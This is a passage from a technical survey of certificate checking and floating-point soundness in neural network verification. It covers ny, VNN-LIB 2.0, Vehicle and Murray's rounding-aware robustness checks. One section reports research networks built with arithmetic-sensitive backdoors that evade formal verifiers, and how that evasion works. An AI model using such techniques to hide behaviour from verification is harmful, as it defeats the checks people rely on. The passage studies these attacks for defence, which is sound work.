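The CROWN bound for the |x| network fits this form. The upper lines are f₁ − z₁/2 ≤ ½ and f₂ − z₂/2 ≤ ½, and the network's equations give z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0. With the multipliers 1, 1 and ½, these add up to f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1. A checker can confirm the sum without implementing CROWN. The same kind of certificate can prove the bounds l and u for the next layer, so a chain of bounds can be derived from the input box and the weights. Gokavarapu also gives a standard form for each inequality, obtained by clearing the denominators and dividing by any common factor, so f₁ − z₁/2 ≤ ½ becomes 2f₁ − z₁ ≤ 1. The conversion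 never changes the sign of both sides, because that would reverse the inequality.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) extends this to a whole search with splits. If one branch has a certificate for y ≤ 1 and the other for y ≤ 0.8, a merging rule gives y ≤ 1 for the parent, which the verifier can then use elsewhere. Another rule derives constraints from contradictions. With the query y ≥ 0.5, the two ReLUs of the |x| network can't both be active, since y would then be x − x = 0. The Farkas vector for this contradiction lets the verifier conclude that at least one is inactive and skip any later branch that assumes both are active.

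Reusing results this way is safe only if each one is recorded with the assumptions behind it. Gokavarapu therefore attaches the assumptions to the certificate and lets the verifier share an inequality between branches only if it holds on the whole region. He proves the rules sound on paper but has not reported an implementation. The second paper only outlines how one might test the method on the VNN-COMP problems.

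### ny

A working program that writes exact certificates, alabsystems' *ny*, appeared in 2026. Andrew Yates wrote this verifier in Rust, and it uses the same methods as α,β-CROWN. It searches in floating point, with limits on the rounding error. When a proof qualifies for a certificate, ny derives the CROWN bound again in exact fractions and writes out the multipliers and the inequalities they combine. To qualify, the network must be a plain sequence of fully connected layers with ReLUs and have at most 8,192 hidden neurons. That limit is larger than any network in the experiments with APTP certificates, but those experiments included convolutional networks, which ny can verify but not certify in this way.

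The documentation's example is a network that computes |x| on [−1, 1]. The certificate uses the multiplier ½ and proves y < 2 over the whole box. Interval arithmetic would fail even here, because it gives only y ≤ 2, which does not rule out y = 2.

A separate program called Clean checks the certificates. In the documentation, alabsystems describes Clean as a kernel checker that replays the certificates from end to end, but gives no theorem that connects acceptance to a property of the network, so it is not clear exactly what acceptance proves. There are Lean proofs of lemmas about the certificates. The developers have also used Kani, a tool that proves properties of Rust code, on a copy of the code for the ReLU bounds. They are still working on connecting that copy to the code that ny runs.

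Such a theorem would have to address the inequalities that a certificate starts from. The checker has to confirm that each one follows from the weights and the input box, which means checking l and u for each ReLU and the formula for its upper line. Without a stated theorem, a user can't tell from the documentation how much of this Clean covers. The mathematics is not difficult, since the upper line needs only the two-part argument above. The same argument could supply the rule that the Imandra checker lacks.

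The documentation also does not make clear whether ny certifies proofs with splits. For branch and bound, it lists only the answer as evidence, and its example certificate rests on a single bound for the whole region. If ny certifies only such bounds, its certificates cover what an incomplete verifier can prove, but not the harder properties that need a search.

For two sets of competition problems, alabsystems reports other kinds of machine-checked evidence. The first set is SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas. A SAT solver wrote proofs for all 50 UNSAT answers, and a checker in Lean accepted them. These proofs are about the formulas, so the user still has to trust the translation between formula and network. The second set consists of nine control systems. For five of them, Lean's kernel has checked a theorem that the system stays safe forever if it stays safe in each single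 step. The evidence that each step is safe still comes from ny's ordinary answers.

Certificates are on by default when the Lean part of ny is enabled. In competition mode, ny switches them off so that it can settle more problems in the time allowed.

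## 2025–2026: from the checked query to the network that runs

A sound checker can establish that a set of constraints has no solution. Anyone relying on this result also needs the constraints to describe the right network and property, and the running network to behave like the one they describe. Researchers have recently defined both requirements much more precisely, but no verified checker for ReLU network certificates covers either.

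### From two files to a query

A verifier usually receives the network as an ONNX file and the property as a VNN-LIB file. The ONNX file contains the weights and a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. The verifier turns these operations into constraints and adds those from the property file to form a query. A checker like the one in Imandra receives this query, not the original files.

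Errors can arise before the verifier starts. Developers train most networks in a library such as PyTorch and then export them to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, and point out that nothing translates the ONNX file back. If the deployed program still uses the original PyTorch network, the proof applies only to the exported copy.

The verifier then has to interpret each operation. For addition, Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation refers readers to other software, such as the Python library NumPy, for how to add tables of numbers with different shapes. When adding the row (10, 20) to a 2 × 2 table, NumPy adds 10 to the first column and 20 to the second. A verifier that added 10 to the first row and 20 to the second would build a query about a different network, and its certificates for that query could still be valid.

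The property file can also be wrong about what enters the network. Suppose a program takes sensor readings from −10 to 10 and divides them by 5 before passing them to the |x| network, so the network's input runs from −2 to 2. If the property file gives the range as −1 to 1, the verifier will prove y < 1.5 and the checker will accept the certificate, but a reading of 10 makes the network output 2. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the quantities a user cares about and the numbers a network receives the embedding gap.

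### What VNN-LIB 2.0 defines

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants of it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a grammar, typing rules and a mathematical meaning. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the |x| query now looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
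  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

Each declaration gives the type and shape of an input or output, so a tool can reject a property file that doesn't fit the network. The typing rules also forbid comparing 0.5 with a whole-number variable or adding 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. A query can now refer to several networks. Previously, users had to merge two networks into one ONNX file to compare them, so they verified a file that they didn't deploy.

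To define what a query means, Roy and colleagues introduce the idea of a network theory, which lists everything a network format has to supply, including its number types and the function each network computes. Given such a theory, answering the query means determining whether some input makes all the assertions true. They wrote these definitions in the theorem prover Agda, which confirms that they fit together.

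However, the network format must supply the function itself, and ONNX still has no formal definition of it. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore gives a precise meaning to properties but not to networks. Roy and colleagues chose this design partly because ONNX keeps changing, and they did not want every release to require a new version of VNN-LIB. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but it had not announced a release date when they wrote.

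Someone could build a verified translator for simple networks without waiting for that group. A fully connected ReLU network needs little more than matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, and their definitions fit on a page. This would require writing those definitions, proving that the translator turns the three operations into the right constraints, and having it reject any file that contains anything else.

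The word "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network's values as real numbers, although the running network will round them. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsound, but they did not want to exclude the many verifiers that work this way. Specifying "float32" instead makes the query about 32-bit arithmetic. Even then, a network theory assigns exactly one function to each network, whereas the same ONNX file can give different results on different machines. A faithful definition would have to fix the order of additions or allow a set of outputs for each input.

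### Verifier results inside theorem provers

Vehicle is a language for writing properties at the level of the whole program. Its compiler produces the verifier's queries, so users don't have to negate the property by hand. It can also export the property to a theorem prover, where users can prove facts about the system around the network.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, demonstrate this with a model of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A network N reads the current and previous values of a position sensor and adjusts the car's velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The proof needs only one fact about the network. If the current reading a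 and the previous reading b both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|N(a, b) + 2a − b| < 1.25.

Marabou's job is to establish this fact. In the theorem prover, a proof by induction over time steps then shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever. Daggitt and colleagues did this in four theorem provers:

| Theorem prover | How the fact about the network enters | Can it check that the network file is unchanged? |
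|---|---|---|
| Agda | A command that asks Vehicle for the stored result | Yes |
| Rocq | An axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | An assumption attached to a group of theorems | No |
| Imandra | An axiom | No |

None of the four checks a proof of the fact. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short value computed from its contents, which makes it possible to detect changes to the file since verification but not a wrong answer from Marabou.

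The provers treat N as an unknown function, and some functions, such as N(a, b) = b − 2a, do have the property. A false answer would therefore not lead to a contradiction, but the theorems would not apply to the network in the car.

Users must also trust Vehicle's compiler to give the verifier and the prover the same property. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch unlikely because the language is small. They argue on paper that the translation is correct, assuming that the type checker and other parts of the compiler work. One of the paper's listings translates the Boolean version of "implies" as "or". This is presumably a misprint, but a compiler with that mistake could export a different property from the one Marabou checked.

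A more realistic example uses a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, trained to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the drug's concentration never exceeds a set limit in a simplified model of the body. The proof's conclusion about this particular network still depends on Marabou's answer.

Daggitt and colleagues expect that certificates could eventually replace these assumptions. Imandra looks like the natural place to start, since it already has the exported property and the verified checker for Marabou's certificates. But the checker's theorem is about a matrix and some bounds, while the exported property is about an unknown function. To connect the two, someone would have to define the network in Imandra and prove that the matrix represents it. Earlier attempts to put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra all had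 trouble with size.

### One network, different behaviour on different machines

The work described so far treats the network's values as exact. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this exact network is the wrong thing to verify, because the network that runs is a different mathematical object. Even if a verifier used exact fractions throughout, its answer would still apply only to the ideal network.

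To demonstrate this, they took a classifier for handwritten digits and added a unit that detects how the software does arithmetic. The simplest version calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses the 1. The unit controls a backdoor that makes the network give wrong labels. One version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit, and another did the reverse.

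Three other networks, Order1, Order2 and Order3, detect the order of additions instead. Szász and colleagues ran them in two software libraries, on a CPU and on a GPU, with one image at a time and with ten. Order1's backdoor was activated in five of these eight settings, Order2's in one, and Order3's in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, Order1 labelled 0.11% of images correctly when they arrived one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

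They then used eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, to test the networks' robustness on 100 images. Every verifier missed the backdoors in the precision network and Order3, and four missed the one in Order2. All eight detected the one in Order1, which is also active in exact arithmetic, so any verifier that is sound for the ideal network must detect it.

For most of the missed backdoors, the verifiers' answers were true of the ideal network, so a perfect certificate checker would have accepted them. The 32-bit version of β-CROWN seems to be an exception. The backdoor in its precision test opens when ω + 1 − ω evaluates to 1, as it does in exact arithmetic. β-CROWN's answer was therefore false even for the ideal network, and exact checking should catch the error.

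Order3 is the least realistic of the networks, since its backdoor never activated in practice. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should reject the network anyway, because it is very hard to list every order in which a complex system might add numbers.

### A bound for every order

The detector in Order3 adds 512 ones, then adds ω and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, the computer rounds away each 1 it adds, so the result is 0 and the backdoor opens. A verifier that adds from left to right and rounds every bound outward gets the interval [512, 512], because every step is exact. Outward rounding therefore doesn't help a verifier that considers only one order.

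Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Interval arithmetic always encloses the exact sum, and it also encloses the sum the network computes if the verifier and the network add in the same order. But if the network's software may add in any order, some computed sums fall outside the interval. Sorting the terms by size does not reliably find the lowest sum the network could compute, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

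A verifier doesn't have to find the worst order, however, if it can afford a looser bound. Murray uses a standard result from numerical analysis. In any order, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a minute allowance for results close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴.

For Order3, n is 514 and the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, so the bound is about 1,028. The exact result is 512, so the result when the network runs could lie between −516 and 1,540. That range includes 0, so a verifier with this bound would not certify that the backdoor stays closed.

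### A margin that absorbs rounding, and one that doesn't

The same kind of bound shows when a proof about real numbers carries over to the running network. Suppose someone adds a third ReLU to the |x| network:

g = ReLU(f₁ + f₂ + B), y = g − B,

where B is a large positive constant. In exact arithmetic B cancels, so y is still |x| and never exceeds 1. A certificate for y < 1.5 is valid, and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

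Let B be 1,000,000. Near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a value by at most 0.03125. Only one addition rounds, because one of f₁ and f₂ is always 0, and subtracting B is exact. The running network's output is therefore at most 1.03125. The rounding error is within the margin, so the property holds for the running network too.

Now let B be 16,777,218, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. Rounding can change g by as much as 1, which is more than the margin. At x = 1, the exact value of g is 16,777,219, halfway between two representable numbers. The usual rule for ties rounds it up to 16,777,220, so y is 2. The running network violates the property, although the certificate is still valid.

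A property can hold even when its margin is smaller than the rounding bound. With B = 1,000,000 and the property y < 1.02, the margin is 0.02 and the rounding bound is 0.03125. But the outputs of the running network are all multiples of 0.0625 and never exceed 1, so the property holds. Comparing the margin with the bound can't prove this, so a verifier that relies on that comparison should answer "unknown".

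### Certifying 32-bit classifiers

Murray turned this reasoning into a robustness check for whole classifiers. It builds on Lipschitz bounds, the method of the certifier verified in Dafny, in which L limits how fast the lead of one label over another can change. The new check requires

lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every competing label. The lead comes from running the network on the original input, and E₁ allows for rounding in that run. E₂ allows for rounding at any other input within the distance ε.

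The program calculates these allowances layer by layer. It multiplies the error from earlier layers by the most that the next layer can amplify it, then adds that layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

Before building the new check, Murray tested whether rounding could defeat the older check, which assumes exact arithmetic. The search covered three image classifiers with their original weights, at the usual values of ε. It found no certified test image that the running network would mislabel after a permitted change, and the margins were much larger than the rounding errors.

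Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit of the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much as in the example with B. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The older check still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the classifiers for clothing and colour photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The new check certified no images on the altered networks.

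On networks without such changes, the cost of allowing for rounding varies. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for six networks:

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding allowed for | With extra measurements | One-off preparation | Time per input, without measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 5.5 s | 2.0 ms |
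| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 10.3 s | 3.8 ms |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 19.5 s | 5.7 ms |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% | 192.4 s | 4.1 ms |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% | 18.4 s | 3.5 ms |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% | 90.8 s | 7.7 ms |

The extra measurements come from running the network again in 64-bit arithmetic to measure how large its values actually are and how far the 32-bit results differ. They recover about half the loss on the colour photographs, where the allowance for rounding uses up more of the margin because the inputs contain many numbers and are very large compared with ε.

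The three image classifiers are substantial networks, with 8 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 512 units each. But they were trained to keep L small, and all six networks are fully connected. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's Rocq proofs cover additions in a fixed sequence, although the underlying bound holds in any order. The work does not yet provide a verified checker for running networks, because the Python certifier is unverified.

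### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and verify the program. The code fixes the order of operations, and general software verifiers already model floating-point numbers bit by bit. In principle, this removes the need for a margin.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for every program, and the property held in 450 of them. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no definite answer for the rest, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They conclude that the tools cannot reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

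The problems they look for are real. SoftSign, which divides x by 1 + |x|, can replace the S-shaped sigmoid functions that some networks use, and it takes less computation. Its output should never decrease as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at about x = 15.000003.

Some neural network verifiers also model rounding directly. One, FMIPVerify, uses mixed integer linear programming. According to Murray, its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in the table.

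### Is a margin enough?

One can read the experiments as support for proofs over real numbers. When Murray did not alter the weights, the search found no certified test image whose certificate rounding could invalidate, and accounting for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic did not reduce the number of certificates. Someone who trained their own network and proved a property with a comfortable margin has good reason to believe that the property also holds for the running network.

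Szász and colleagues would object that this assumes the weights are well behaved, which a proof about real numbers doesn't establish. The objection is decisive when the network comes from an untrusted source. A network with B = 1,000,000 and one with B = 16,777,218 are equivalent in exact arithmetic, so the certificate can't distinguish them.

A margin is enough if it exceeds a proven bound on how far this particular network's deployed outputs can drift from its real-number outputs. This gives a proof about the deployed arithmetic while leaving the hard search to verifiers that work with real numbers. The approach currently scales much better than bit-by-bit verification.

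Such a proof could use the Imandra checker unchanged. For the |x| network with B = 1,000,000, the user would ask Marabou to prove y < 1.46875 instead of y < 1.5. A valid certificate for the stricter property would leave exactly the 0.03125 needed for rounding. For robustness, the query would require the expected label to lead by more than the rounding allowance. A single allowance would be enough, since the certificate covers every input in the region and doesn't depend on a measured lead.

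Murray's theory can be used to calculate the allowance for fully connected networks from any valid limits on the size of each layer's values. Marabou's bounds on the hidden units could supply those limits once the bounds have proofs. No published system is known to combine the two.

The user would also have to make sure the deployed software does the kind of arithmetic the calculation assumes. Changing the order of additions is harmless if the bound covers every order. But the bound may no longer apply if the software replaces an ordinary convolution with the Winograd algorithm, or if the network runs on a chip that rounds to fewer digits.
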